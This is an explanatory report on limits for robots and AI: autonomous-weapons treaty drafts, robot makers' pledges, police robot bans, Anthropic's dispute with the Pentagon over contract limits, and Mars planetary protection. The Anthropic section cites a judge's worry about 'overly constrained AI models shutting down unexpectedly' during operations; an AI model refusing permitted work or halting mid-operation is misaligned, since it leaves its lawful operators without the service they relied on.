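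It is harder still for a weapon to judge whether a person is a lawful target. A soldier who surrenders or collapses from a wound gains protection within seconds, and there is no single agreed way to surrender. Some countries treat a white flag as surrender, while others treat it only as a wish to talk. A sensor may also have trouble telling a soldier who is putting down a rifle from one who is about to raise it. The ICRC also gives the case of a civilian who steals weapons from a base. The thief is a lawful target during the theft if it is meant to help the enemy, but not if it is for personal gain, and no target profile includes that motive.

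Proportionality is also hard to judge in advance because a target's value depends on the rest of the operation. Arkin's ethical governor had the same problem.

Opponents reply that a commander who sets a search zone and a time limit before launching a weapon against warships, as in the earlier example, has already exercised human judgment by applying the law to the facts. The ICRC itself insists that a person always makes the decision to launch. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a September 2026 preparatory meeting, Russia's delegate saw no convincing case for more restrictions. He added that such weapons could reduce harm and that each state should choose its own forms of human control.

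The ICRC accepts part of this, since it holds that deciding to launch can be a proper legal judgment if the limits are tight enough. The remaining dispute is about how tight they must be, and existing law sets no figures for hours or square kilometres. Austria told the same meeting that without common rules there would be "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". That is a good reason for the second tier even if one trusts every commander. The legal case for a permanent ban on targeting people is less secure, because it depends partly on what software can't do at present. If a machine could recognise surrender and injury as reliably as a soldier does, much of that case would no longer hold, though the machine still couldn't see a person's motive, which soldiers often can't see either.

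### The moral argument

Many supporters of a ban have a moral objection that would apply even to a robot that attacked only lawful targets and made fewer mistakes than any soldier. They think it would still wrong the people it killed, because software would have sorted them into a category from sensor readings and nobody would have considered whether they should die. On this view, respecting a person's dignity requires whoever kills them to at least recognise them as a human being and take responsibility for the decision. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, told the Human Rights Council in 2013 that machines have neither morality nor mortality and so should not have power over life and death. In a paper for governments, ICRC (2026) described the problem as "effectively delegating life-and-death decisions to machines".

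Critics answer that a gunner firing artillery from 20 kilometres away also knows nothing about the people under the shell, and that nobody thinks about the particular person who steps on a mine. Soldiers who do see their victims sometimes kill out of hatred, which does not respect the victims' dignity either. And if robots really did kill fewer civilians, insisting that humans do the killing would mean that some people died for a principle they might not share.

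An important difference between artillery and an autonomous weapon is that gunners or their commander choose the place and moment to fire, and no device examines the people there to choose which of them to kill. The comparison with mines is harder for the critics to use, because a sensor, not a person, sets off a mine, and most countries have banned anti-personnel mines. But they did so mainly because these mines kill civilians indiscriminately, often long after the fighting has ended, so the ban is weak evidence that governments accept the argument from dignity.

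Supporters can accept that a treaty might lead to more deaths, just as some people would forbid torture even when it might produce useful information. This will not persuade someone who cares only about the number of deaths, and no experiment could settle the disagreement. The argument also doesn't fully fit the two-tier proposal. A drone that finds a tank by its shape kills a crew whom nobody considered as individuals, yet the second tier would allow the strike. Supporters can reply that the software classified a vehicle, not a person, but that distinction may be weak when the strike kills the people inside.

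### The security argument

A third worry, raised in the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), is that weapons built to target people could reach police forces, armed groups and criminals. Police may use force only when it is absolutely necessary and as a last resort, and a weapon that fires at anyone matching a profile can't judge whether those conditions are met. Autonomous weapons would also let a ruler or a gang attack people without finding enough fighters willing to do it.

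Autonomous weapons act so fast that they could escalate a clash before anyone understood it, and ICRC (2021) listed escalation among the risks in its original position. For example, two rival navies might leave their automatic defences switched on in a crowded strait. One system could mistake a drone's turn for an attack and shoot it down, and the other side's system could return fire, with both governments learning of the exchange only after it was over. In a comparable stock market accident in May 2010, automated trading helped drive American share prices down by about 9% and most of the way back up in roughly half an hour. Exchanges cancelled many of the worst trades afterwards, but nobody can cancel a missile strike after it lands. The comparison is only an analogy, and is weak evidence of how likely such a clash is.

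The obvious objection to a treaty is that it would restrain only the countries that obey it, leaving them to face enemies that don't. An armed group can put freely available software on a hobby drone, and a government could cheat by adding an autonomous mode in a software update. Fast automatic defences may also calm a crisis, since leaders who trust them have less reason to strike first.

Supporters reply that a treaty can reduce harm without stopping everyone, because it affects what armies order, what factories make in bulk and what dealers can sell openly. The ICRC points to the vast fall in mine victims since the 1997 ban, although it admits that mines have not been eliminated because military powers are reluctant to give them up before their rivals do. But in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all neighbours of Russia, began to leave the mine treaty. Governments apparently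 become more likely to abandon weapons bans when they expect to be invaded, which is also when they would most want autonomous weapons.

The two halves of the security argument support different parts of the proposal. Concern about armed groups and police is a reason to ban weapons that target people. Concern about escalation is a reason to strictly supervise weapons that the second tier would permit, because escalation is more likely to begin with ships, aircraft and missile batteries.

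### The rolling text of December 2025

States have turned some of this into draft clauses in the *Rolling text* (2025) of the group of governmental experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). The version dated December 18 has five parts, called boxes. According to its preface, agreement is provisional because "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". The draft doesn't settle whether an eventual instrument would be binding.

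Box I describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A system still counts if an operator set the parameters of its targets, or if someone uses it only to damage objects or injure people. States may later change the description or exclude certain types of system.

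The only words in square brackets, which mark disputed wording, are the opening phrase of Box I. That phrase limits the definition to the CCW's scope and to these draft elements, so keeping it would make the definition harder to apply elsewhere, for instance to policing. The word "identify" is also contentious, though it has no brackets. The chair had restored it, and Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that some observers feared it would narrow the definition. For example, a manufacturer might argue that a weapon that homes in on any source of heat doesn't identify anything.

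Box II mostly restates existing law. It places legal obligations on states, warring parties and individuals, "not on machines". Where no treaty applies, custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" still protect people under its terms. This old formula gives the dignity argument some legal basis.

Box III prohibits states from using an autonomous weapon that causes unnecessary suffering, is inherently indiscriminate or can't comply with humanitarian law for any other reason. They also may not direct one at civilians, or use one if they can't anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. All of this would be unlawful with any weapon. Another clause goes further and bars states from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that can't comply, but it lets them keep a few for training and for developing countermeasures. The chair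 took this exception from the cluster munitions treaty. According to Acheson, one participant objected that the draft left out other parts of that treaty, such as its reporting duties.

Box III also contains the draft's central phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The text calls this necessary for lawful use but never defines it. Instead, it lists measures that states "should" take, including having a person assess the legal obligations and preventing the system from "significantly" changing its own mission without human intervention. The phrase is nearly as flexible as the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment", but critics can check a weapon against the listed measures.

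Several of the measures resemble the ICRC's second tier in a weaker form.

| Issue | ICRC's proposal | December 2025 text |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable effects | Ban on the weapon and its use | Ban on use if users can't anticipate and limit the effects as the law requires |
| People as targets | Ban | No specific ban |
| Objects as targets | Only objects that are military by nature | States should restrict use to "military objects" |
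| Time, area and scale | Binding limits | States should set limits |
| Civilians nearby | No use where civilians or civilian objects are present | States should set a perimeter and minimise the likelihood of harm |
| Stopping the weapon | Supervision and timely intervention, or self-destruction where necessary | States should ensure timely deactivation, self-destruction or both |

The most disputed word has been "control". It suggests some power over what happens after launch, whereas a commander can exercise judgment before launch and then do nothing more. At the March 2026 session, the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* (Varella, 2026). The American phrase would shift attention from what the operator could do about the weapon to whether the operator acted honestly and carefully. Turkey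 could accept "control", but in a United Nations transcript its delegate interprets the word as creating no new legal standard and not requiring constant direct control.

Box IV covers the rest of a weapon's life cycle. It says states should review a weapon's legality, review it again after important modifications, test the weapon under realistic conditions, train its operators and reduce bias, including operators' tendency to trust the machine too readily. Stop Killer Robots (2026) wanted Box IV to become the basis for legal rules and pointed out that Additional Protocol I already obliges states to review new weapons. Box V keeps responsibility with states and individuals and requires states to investigate possible violations. It also recommends controls that operators can understand.

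Supporters of a treaty lost several of these clauses in September 2026, when the expert group adopted its final report. The chair had already removed the clause on making and transferring unlawful weapons. He explains in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the session, that some delegations rejected "shall" because it is treaty language, while "should" might have weakened states' existing duties. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) attributes further cuts to pressure from Russia, the United States and others. The final report no longer mentions ethical considerations or the design and development of weapons, and it refers only to humanitarian law, where earlier drafts covered international law in general. It also omits requirements that weapons be predictable, reliable,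 explainable and traceable, which the chair had added after December. According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays a Washington Post report, a duty for people to review targets identified by AI was also removed.

The final report still describes the weapons, restricts those that can't comply with humanitarian law and affirms the need for human control and judgment. Human Rights Watch considered that enough to begin negotiating a treaty. In November the parties agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*).

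### Three weapons under the proposed rules

A ship's missile-defence gun is an autonomous weapon under both the ICRC's definition and the December text, even though its crew set the parameters and its targets are objects. At sea it would satisfy both sets of rules fairly easily, because an incoming missile is military by nature, the gun covers a small area for a short time, and an operator can switch it off. A gun of the same type defending a base inside a city would have more difficulty meeting them. American forces used such guns in Baghdad, with shells that burst in the air to protect people below. The December text could allow that if the army limited the risk enough, but the ICRC's rule against use near civilians apparently could not. Negotiators would probably have to write an exception for missile defence, or many states would refuse to sign.

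A drone that follows a vehicle its operator has marked falls outside both definitions, because a person chose the target. The ICRC expressly excludes weapons whose only relevant autonomy is locking on to a target that someone has chosen. Ordinary law still applies, so the operator has to call off the attack, if feasible, on learning that the vehicle is carrying civilians. If the vehicle drives behind a building and the drone picks up a similar one on the other side, the classification becomes doubtful, because the software has arguably selected a new target. The December text covers any system that "can" do this, but leaves unclear whether a tracking error counts. A treaty would need to specify how long a drone may search for a lost target before it has to break off or get its operator's approval.

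The two sets of rules differ most on sentry robots that fire at any person in a zone. The ICRC's ban would cover all such robots, even if the zone had a fence and warning signs. Wording that the ICRC proposed in August 2026 would prohibit weapons triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact" of a person, which echoes the treaty on anti-personnel mines.

The robot's owner could defend its use under the December text, which has no specific ban on targeting people. The owner might claim that anyone who climbs two fences into a marked military zone is an enemy fighter. But being in a zone doesn't make someone a combatant. A lost child or a deserter with raised hands could cross the same fences, and firing at either would be illegal. The owner would have to show that the robot could distinguish such people from fighters, or that none of them could get in. Read literally, the recommendation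 to attack only "military objects" would also count against the robot, since a person isn't an object. The ICRC read it as a limit to objects that are military by nature and complained that the drafters had removed it by the summer of 2026.

The owner could also avoid the dispute by making the robot wait for a soldier to approve each shot. Without an automatic mode, the robot would no longer be an autonomous weapon under either definition, even if the soldier approved every shot within a second.

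## The case for makers and police forces refusing armed uses

A treaty on autonomous weapons may be years away, and it wouldn't cover an armed robot that a police officer operates by remote control. Meanwhile, some makers, sellers and buyers of robots have set their own limits. A manufacturer can refuse to arm its machines, an AI company can rule out certain uses in its contracts, and a city can forbid its police to kill with robots. These refusals take effect at once and don't need the consent of Russia or the United States.

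### The makers' pledge of 2022

In October 2022 six companies published an open letter promising not to weaponize their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software behind them, and not to help anyone else do so. Michigan Tech's *Leading robotics firms say general purpose robots should not be weaponized* (2022) lists the companies as Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree. Boston Dynamics makes Spot, probably the best-known four-legged robot, and Unitree is a Chinese company that sells similar machines for much less. The six also promised to review customers' plans where possible and to explore technical features that would make the robots harder to misuse.

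In their letter, still online as ANYbotics' *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*, the companies argued that new robots are cheaper, easier to operate and able to reach places older ones couldn't, and that untrustworthy people could misuse them. Robert Playter, then Boston Dynamics' chief executive, was worried about people fitting makeshift weapons to robots they had bought, according to The Robot Report. He added that society would accept the technology only if the public could trust it, which gives makers a commercial reason as well as a moral one to refuse armed uses.

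The pledge is broader than the proposed treaty in that it rules out mounting a rifle on a remotely driven robot as well as on an autonomous one. It is otherwise narrow, applying only to the signatories' own general-purpose robots, and they said they did not object to the existing technologies governments use for defence and policing. They can still sell unarmed robots to armies, and Boston Dynamics built its early legged machines with American military research money. Nobody outside the companies checks whether they keep the pledge.

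Other makers have pursued military uses. A year before the letter, Ghost Robotics of Philadelphia showed one of its four-legged robots at a US Army trade show with another company's rifle mounted on its back. By December 2022, Michigan Tech noted, a Chinese company had a robot dog, armed with a machine gun, that a drone could drop into place. Foundation also wants armies to use its Phantom humanoids.

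Unitree's experience shows how little control a maker may have after a sale. In May 2024 Chinese state television showed soldiers on an exercise in Cambodia with a rifle-carrying robot dog that observers identified as a Unitree model. Unitree said it did not sell to the Chinese military. That could be true, since an army can buy a commercial robot from a dealer and attach the rifle itself.

None of the pledge's six signatories appears to have publicly withdrawn as of late 2026. Boston Dynamics has also campaigned for laws that would bind people who did not sign the pledge.

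### Police robots in Dallas and San Francisco

On July 7, 2016, a gunman killed five police officers in Dallas and held out for hours inside a college building. When negotiations failed, police put about a pound of explosive on the arm of a bomb-disposal robot, drove it up to a wall he was behind and detonated the explosive, killing him. It was apparently the first time American police had deliberately killed someone with a robot. A grand jury later declined to charge the officers involved.

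An operator steered the Dallas robot throughout, and people chose the target and the moment to detonate, so the objection to it differs from the objection to autonomous weapons. American police may generally use lethal force only against a serious threat to themselves or others, and a robot removes much of the threat to officers who would otherwise have to approach. If the suspect can't reach anyone else, police may have time to wait, send in a phone or use gas. Opponents fear that a safe way to kill will tempt police not to wait. The police chief, David Brown, maintained that every other option would have exposed officers to grave danger, which was a serious reason after five deaths.

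California police need approval from a local governing body before they acquire or use "military equipment", which includes weaponized vehicles, according to the California Senate Public Safety Committee. When San Francisco's police drafted their equipment policy in 2022, Aaron Peskin, a city supervisor, proposed a sentence forbidding the use of robots as force against any person. The department struck it out and asked for permission to kill with a robot if lives were in imminent danger and no other option would work as well.

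The Board of Supervisors approved lethal use of police robots on November 29, 2022, by 8 votes to 3. It added that officers must first try other force or de-escalation, or conclude that these would not work, and that only a few senior officers could authorise such use. The department had no armed robots and said it had no plans to fit guns to them, but it wanted to be able to send in robots carrying explosives. After a week of protests, the board reversed itself on December 6. It banned lethal use for the time being and sent the question back to a committee, so a later board could still allow it.

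San Francisco's elected supervisors refused armed uses of robots over the objections of the city's police. Oakland's police dropped the idea themselves that autumn, after discussing a robot that could fire shotgun rounds.

### State laws

Some states already restrict armed drones. North Dakota has barred its police from putting lethal weapons on drones since 2015, though they may use less lethal ones. Bills that would also cover ground robots have progressed more slowly.

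The bill that has advanced furthest may be the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act to ensure the responsible use of advanced robotic technologies* (2025), which Representative Lindsay Sabadosa filed. It would prohibit people from making, selling or operating robots or drones with weapons mounted on them. Boston Dynamics supports the bill, and one of the company's lawyers testified for it in July 2025 (Wessling, *Experts support Massachusetts bill to ban weaponized robots*, 2025). The House scheduled a vote for May 20, 2026, on a version with criminal penalties, according to Hoodline's *Beacon Hill Moves To Pull The Plug On Armed Robots* (2026). Two months later the bill was still not law, but the law firm Mintz (2026) gave it a realistic chance of passing before the formal session ended.

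A similar California bill, the California Legislature's *Weapons* (2025), failed in February 2026. New York's was in committee in January, according to BillTrack50's *NY S03133*. It would not have stopped the Dallas police, because it exempts law enforcement and the military, as Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots* points out. Such laws address the makeshift weapons that worried Playter but let governments decide for themselves whether to arm robots.

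### Anthropic's two exceptions

The best-documented refusal concerns software. Anthropic makes Claude, a language model that can analyse documents and operate other programs, and American defence and intelligence agencies have used it since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or see how the military used the model.

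In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave it until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would exclude it as a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs.

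Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused on February 26. He argued that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, which could not match the judgment of trained troops and needed guardrails that didn't yet exist. He did not rule such weapons out permanently, and had offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), Anthropic supported every other lawful national security use. It later added that operational decisions belong to the military and that its exceptions concerned broad areas of use, not particular operations, a distinction it had also made during the talks.

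Hegseth held that the armed forces must be able to use Claude for every lawful purpose, and that a company should not have a veto over their operations. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied that it wanted either of the forbidden uses. In remarks quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, he called mass surveillance of Americans illegal and said the Pentagon did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". On this account, the Pentagon was defending its right to set the rule itself.

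Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, also gave practical reasons. He recalled Anthropic's leaders telling him in December that the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. No commander could rely on that during a missile attack. Michael also doubted that Claude would stay available, because an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about its use in an operation abroad. Before the Pentagon acted, Amodei had told it that Anthropic did not object to that use.

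### What the government did, and where the case stands

On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. On March 3 he formally designated it a supply chain risk under two procurement laws. Anthropic sued in two courts.

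In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She found that the government had breached the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising the government's views on AI. The law at issue deals with adversaries who might sabotage a system, and Anthropic had shown that it could not alter or shut down a model once the military had installed it. Lin also cited an email that Michael sent Anthropic the day after the designation, saying he thought the two sides were "very close" to a contract. But she accepted that the Pentagon may choose another supplier.

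The appeals court in Washington ruled the other way on September 25, by two votes to one, under a 2018 law with a broader definition of risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The military will need new versions of Claude, and Anthropic's training shapes how each one behaves. Katsas took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read the law as aimed at deception, not at a contractor that openly enforces its terms.

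| Government action | Effect | Latest ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order to federal agencies | Agencies stop using Anthropic's products | Lin blocked it |
| Hegseth's order to contractors | Military contractors do no business with Anthropic | Lin struck it down |
| Designation under the older procurement law | Anthropic can't supply national security systems | Lin set it aside |
| Exclusion under the 2018 law | No Claude in Pentagon systems or in contractors' work for the Pentagon | Appeals court upheld it |

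The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude, Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

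### Whether refusal changes what armies use

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had "many other vendors" that had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater" in an internal message, and apologised for it after it leaked. Similarly, other companies took over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that analyses drone footage, when Google gave it up in 2018 after thousands of its employees protested. In 2025 Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons.

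Anthropic's refusal has probably not kept any weapon off the battlefield. A drone can recognise tanks with a vision network much smaller than a model like Claude, and many companies can build one. The robot makers have the same problem with cheap legged machines. Their pledge could not have prevented the Dallas killing either, since the police adapted a robot designed for bomb disposal.

A refusal can matter more when there are few good suppliers. Hegseth credited Claude with "exquisite capabilities", and the Pentagon allowed up to 180 days to remove it, so replacing it presumably took some effort. A maker's warning that its product is unreliable is also useful to reviewers and investigators, even if the army buys from someone else. If a weapon later fails in the way the maker predicted, officials can't easily claim that nobody could have known.

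Refusal by a buyer is more effective than refusal by a maker. If a city forbids its police to kill with robots, a willing manufacturer can't get around the ban by offering a better price. But the ban covers only one city, and a later council can repeal it.

### Whether companies should decide

Many people who dislike autonomous weapons may still be uneasy about a company deciding how a country defends itself. Voters can't remove its directors, and the directors don't see the intelligence that commanders see. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier that becomes essential to military operations while keeping control over lawful uses of its technology.

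The usual reply is that a seller who declines a contract isn't commanding anyone, and the government can buy elsewhere. This is convincing if both sides know the limit before they sign, but less so if the limit is vague. For example, software that decides which of 30 incoming drones a ship's gun should shoot first might or might not count as autonomous warfare. If the supplier has to settle such questions during a deployment, it gets a say in operations, even if it didn't intend to. A precise definition in the contract would address much of the Pentagon's concern, but not its worry about how the supplier trains the next version.

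Leaving the decision to companies also has a drawback for people who want strict limits, because it allows Foundation to offer humanoid soldiers just as it allows Anthropic to refuse. A company can also drop a promise easily, as Google did.

Refusing has also become more expensive. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures together could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label, and Anthropic made a similar argument when it asked for the rehearing, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The majority answered that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its opinions. Even so, a smaller company that couldn't survive such a loss would probably accept the Pentagon's terms.

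Congress could settle part of the dispute by banning some kinds of autonomous weapon. Because a contract for "any lawful use" covers only what the law permits, the ban would apply under every contract, including those of companies that never objected.

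## The case for keeping robots out of particular places

Some limits on robots depend only on where the machine goes. A rover that carries Earth bacteria into damp Martian soil does the same damage whether a person or its own software steered it there. People who want to close certain places to robots therefore don't have to define autonomy, but they need to know which places are vulnerable, and this is still uncertain for Mars.

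### How planetary protection works

Planetary protection aims to keep Earth life off other worlds, where scientists could mistake it for native life, and to keep any alien organisms from reaching Earth. The main rules come from the Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body. COSPAR (2026) describes its policy as voluntary and not legally binding, so it has force only where a government or space agency adopts it. The policy sorts missions by destination and by whether they fly past, land or return to Earth.

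| Category | Missions | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| I | Any mission to a body of little interest for the origin of life, such as Jupiter's moon Io | Very few |
| II | Missions to Venus, the Moon, comets and the giant planets | Mostly records, including where the hardware ends up |
| III | Flybys and orbiters of Mars and, by default, of icy worlds | Clean assembly and a low risk of contamination |
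| IVa | Mars landers that don't look for living organisms | At most 300,000 spores on surfaces, averaging no more than 300 per square metre |
| IVb | Mars landers that do look for them | At most 30 spores on the lander's surfaces, or on the parts that handle samples |
| IVc | Missions that enter a special region of Mars | At most 30 spores on the lander's surfaces, or on the parts that touch the region if the robot drives or drills into it |
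| V | Missions that return samples | Containment of Mars samples until laboratories test or sterilise them |

A special region is a part of Mars where Earth organisms are likely to reproduce, or where Martian life has a good chance of existing. For Earth organisms, COSPAR's definition requires a place to reach a temperature of −28°C and a water activity of 0.5 at the same time. Water activity is the vapour pressure of the water in a material divided by that of pure water, so it is 1 for pure water and close to 0 for very dry soil.

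Both limits include a safety margin. Slides published by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, give −18°C as the coldest temperature at which studies had found organisms reproducing. They also show that experts lowered the temperature limit from −20°C in 2006 to −28°C in 2015.

Special regions are much harder to find than to define. In a 2015 review, the National Academies called identifying them problematic because it takes detailed knowledge of conditions on and below the surface. An orbiter can't measure the humidity a few centimetres under a slope. COSPAR has not yet identified any special region on the basis of possible Martian life. A spacecraft could also create one by accident, for example if its hot power source crashed into buried ice and melted it.

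The rules differ a lot between worlds. Missions landing near the Moon's poles must list the organic materials they carry but have no spore limit. A mission to an icy world such as Europa must show that the chance of putting a living Earth organism anywhere warmer than −28°C is below 1 in 10,000 over 1,000 years. It can avoid most of these requirements if its hardware is very unlikely to reach such a place in that time. One example is Jupiter's moon Ganymede, where scientists calculated that material would take at least 7,000 years to sink to the warmer ice.

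### How engineers measure cleanliness

Technicians collect microbes from the spacecraft's surfaces and heat the sample to 80°C for 15 minutes. This kills most active cells but spares spores, the tough dormant form of some bacteria. The technicians then keep the survivors on a nutrient jelly at 32°C for 72 hours and count what grows. The count indicates how clean the spacecraft is, but it leaves out the many microbes that don't grow on that jelly.

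Engineers calculate whether a spacecraft meets the 30-spore limit for categories IVb and IVc rather than counting the spores. They first clean the hardware to the ordinary limit of 300,000, then apply a treatment known to cut the number of living organisms by a factor of at least 10,000, which brings the calculated total to 30 or fewer. NASA treated its two Viking landers this way in the 1970s by baking them whole. Modern electronics tolerate such heat less well, so later missions have usually sterilised only some parts.

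### Why rovers have stayed away from possible water

Curiosity, the NASA rover that has explored Gale Crater since 2012, met only the ordinary limit on contamination. On some slopes, orbiters photographed dark streaks that seemed to grow and fade with the seasons, and some scientists thought salty water might be causing them. The streaks were therefore possible special regions, and Curiosity was not clean enough to touch them. NASA also had to choose a landing site for Perseverance that avoided special regions.

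Europe's ExoMars rover, which has yet to launch, has a drill and instruments that could detect living organisms. According to *Habitability on Early Mars and the Search for Biosignatures*, the rover's builders are sterilising everything that touches a sample but cleaning the rest only to the ordinary limit. The rover is therefore allowed to look for life only outside special regions. Its science team considers this the right approach because the rover is mainly looking for traces of ancient life.

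In *Searching for Life on Mars Before It Is Too Late*, Fairén, Parro and colleagues (2017) argued that it is absurd for the rules to keep robots out of the places where life is most likely to exist. They accepted that no area is formally off limits, but thought agencies stayed away because the cleaning cost so much. In their view, Curiosity could at least have tested the streaks for brine. Without that test, they expected that learning the same thing would take another multibillion-dollar mission.

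Fairén and colleagues also thought the danger of contaminating Mars was small. Radiation, cold, dryness and reactive chemicals kill microbes on the Martian surface, and no experiment had shown Earth organisms forming a lasting community under all those conditions together. They reasoned that any Earth organisms able to survive on Mars would already be there, since dirty spacecraft have been landing for decades and meteorites have travelled between the planets for far longer. If a rover did find a microbe, scientists could use its genetic sequence to check whether it belonged to a known Earth family.

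The argument about earlier arrivals is incomplete, because a microbe that can grow only in rare damp pockets may have landed many times in dry dust without reaching one. A rover that drives to such a pocket and drills into it could carry the microbe there.

John Rummel and Catharine Conley, then NASA's planetary protection officer, disputed nearly all of this in a published reply. They doubted that special regions were the best places to look, and thought the cleaning was affordable. They argued that Martian life might not use DNA, which would make comparing sequences useless. They added that Curiosity's chemistry laboratory had already picked up enough contamination from Earth to hide a Martian signal. Driving up to the streaks might also have trapped the rover and ended the mission.

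In their rejoinder, *Is Searching for Martian Life a Priority for the Mars Community?*, Fairén, Parro and colleagues (2018) pointed to the admission that nobody had confirmed a single special region, and asked what the rules were protecting. The rules presumably protect any place that might turn out to be a special region, since nobody can remove bacteria from an aquifer after the fact. But the question does expose a circular problem, because confirming whether a place is wet may require a visit, and the place counts as too wet to visit until someone confirms that it isn't.

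Engineers could sterilise only part of the robot. COSPAR already lets a rover drive into a special region if the parts that touch it are clean enough and stay clean on the way. Those parts would include the wheels as well as the drill, and the wheels pick up whatever falls off the rest of the rover. This approach would be difficult, but probably cheaper than heat-sterilising the whole vehicle.

Fairén and colleagues' strongest argument is that if people are going anyway, it makes sense to search the best sites first with fairly clean robots. A robot's microbes die off and aren't replaced, while a human habitat keeps its microbes alive and will leak them. COSPAR partly agrees, since it wants robots to examine any unfamiliar site before a crew enters. The urgency depends on when people will arrive. Fairén and colleagues expected crews on Mars after 2030, but a White House order of December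 2025 set a date only for returning to the Moon (2028) and called for preparations for Mars.

American policy is already shifting towards crewed missions. *NASA Office of Planetary Protection Update and Status* (Benardini, Lalime and colleagues, 2026) lists NASA's directive on human missions to Mars as cancelled, and gives September 24, 2026, as the expiry date of the agency's requirements for robotic missions. In December 2025 a National Academies committee said Mars policy needs a "paradigm shift". Scientific American reported that an earlier review board had suggested dividing the planet into "astrobiology zones", which scientists would keep clean, and "human exploration zones", where contamination would be acceptable. Zones would make the limits depend even more on place. But wind can carry dust across their borders, and someone would have to draw them with the same incomplete knowledge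 of where the water is.

### What the Outer Space Treaty requires

COSPAR's policy is meant to help states comply with the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which is binding. Several of the treaty's articles apply to autonomous machines, although no clause is specifically about them (reprinted in United Nations, 2002). Article IX requires states to explore other worlds in a way that avoids "their harmful contamination", and to prevent harmful changes to Earth's environment from extraterrestrial material. It doesn't define "harmful". A state must also consult other states before an activity that could seriously interfere with their peaceful exploration.

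Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty is the closest thing in force to a place-based ban on armed robots. It reserves the Moon and other celestial bodies for peaceful purposes and forbids military bases, manoeuvres and tests of "any type of weapons" there. A robot gun on the Moon would break these rules if an army tested it or used it to guard a base, even if a soldier on Earth approved every shot. An unarmed rover that an army built for scientific research would be allowed.

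Article IV is much weaker in orbit, where it bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction but not conventional ones. A satellite that autonomously chose another satellite to ram would not violate it, although other international law could still forbid the attack.

Article I of the Outer Space Treaty guarantees "free access to all areas of celestial bodies", and Article II prevents any state from claiming territory. So no country can close a valley on Mars to everyone else's robots. It can only restrict its own missions and companies and try to persuade others to do the same.

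Article VI makes states responsible for what their companies do in space and requires "authorization and continuing supervision" of those activities. If a company's rover drove into a special region because of a choice its software made, the company's government would still be responsible.

But it is unclear what a government has to do to supervise such a machine. The article probably requires the government to keep checking the company throughout the mission and be able to order changes, since it refers to the activities of companies, not the movements of their machines. The radio delay also rules out having an official watch the rover and stop it, as a human supervisor could with a robot on Earth.

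For a rover that plans its own route, a licence could require a stored map of forbidden areas with a margin for errors in the rover's position. It could also require the company to report software updates before sending them, keep a record of the rover's decisions and ensure the rover stops if it loses contact with Earth for too long. These conditions would give the word "continuing" some practical meaning, since a licence granted once before launch can't cover software that changes afterwards. The treaty doesn't require any of these measures, so each government decides how strict to be.

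Supervision has failed even in simple matters. In 2019 a private Israeli lander crashed on the Moon carrying thousands of dried tardigrades, microscopic animals that can survive extreme conditions. An American group had put them aboard and, according to its founder, had not told the lander's operators.

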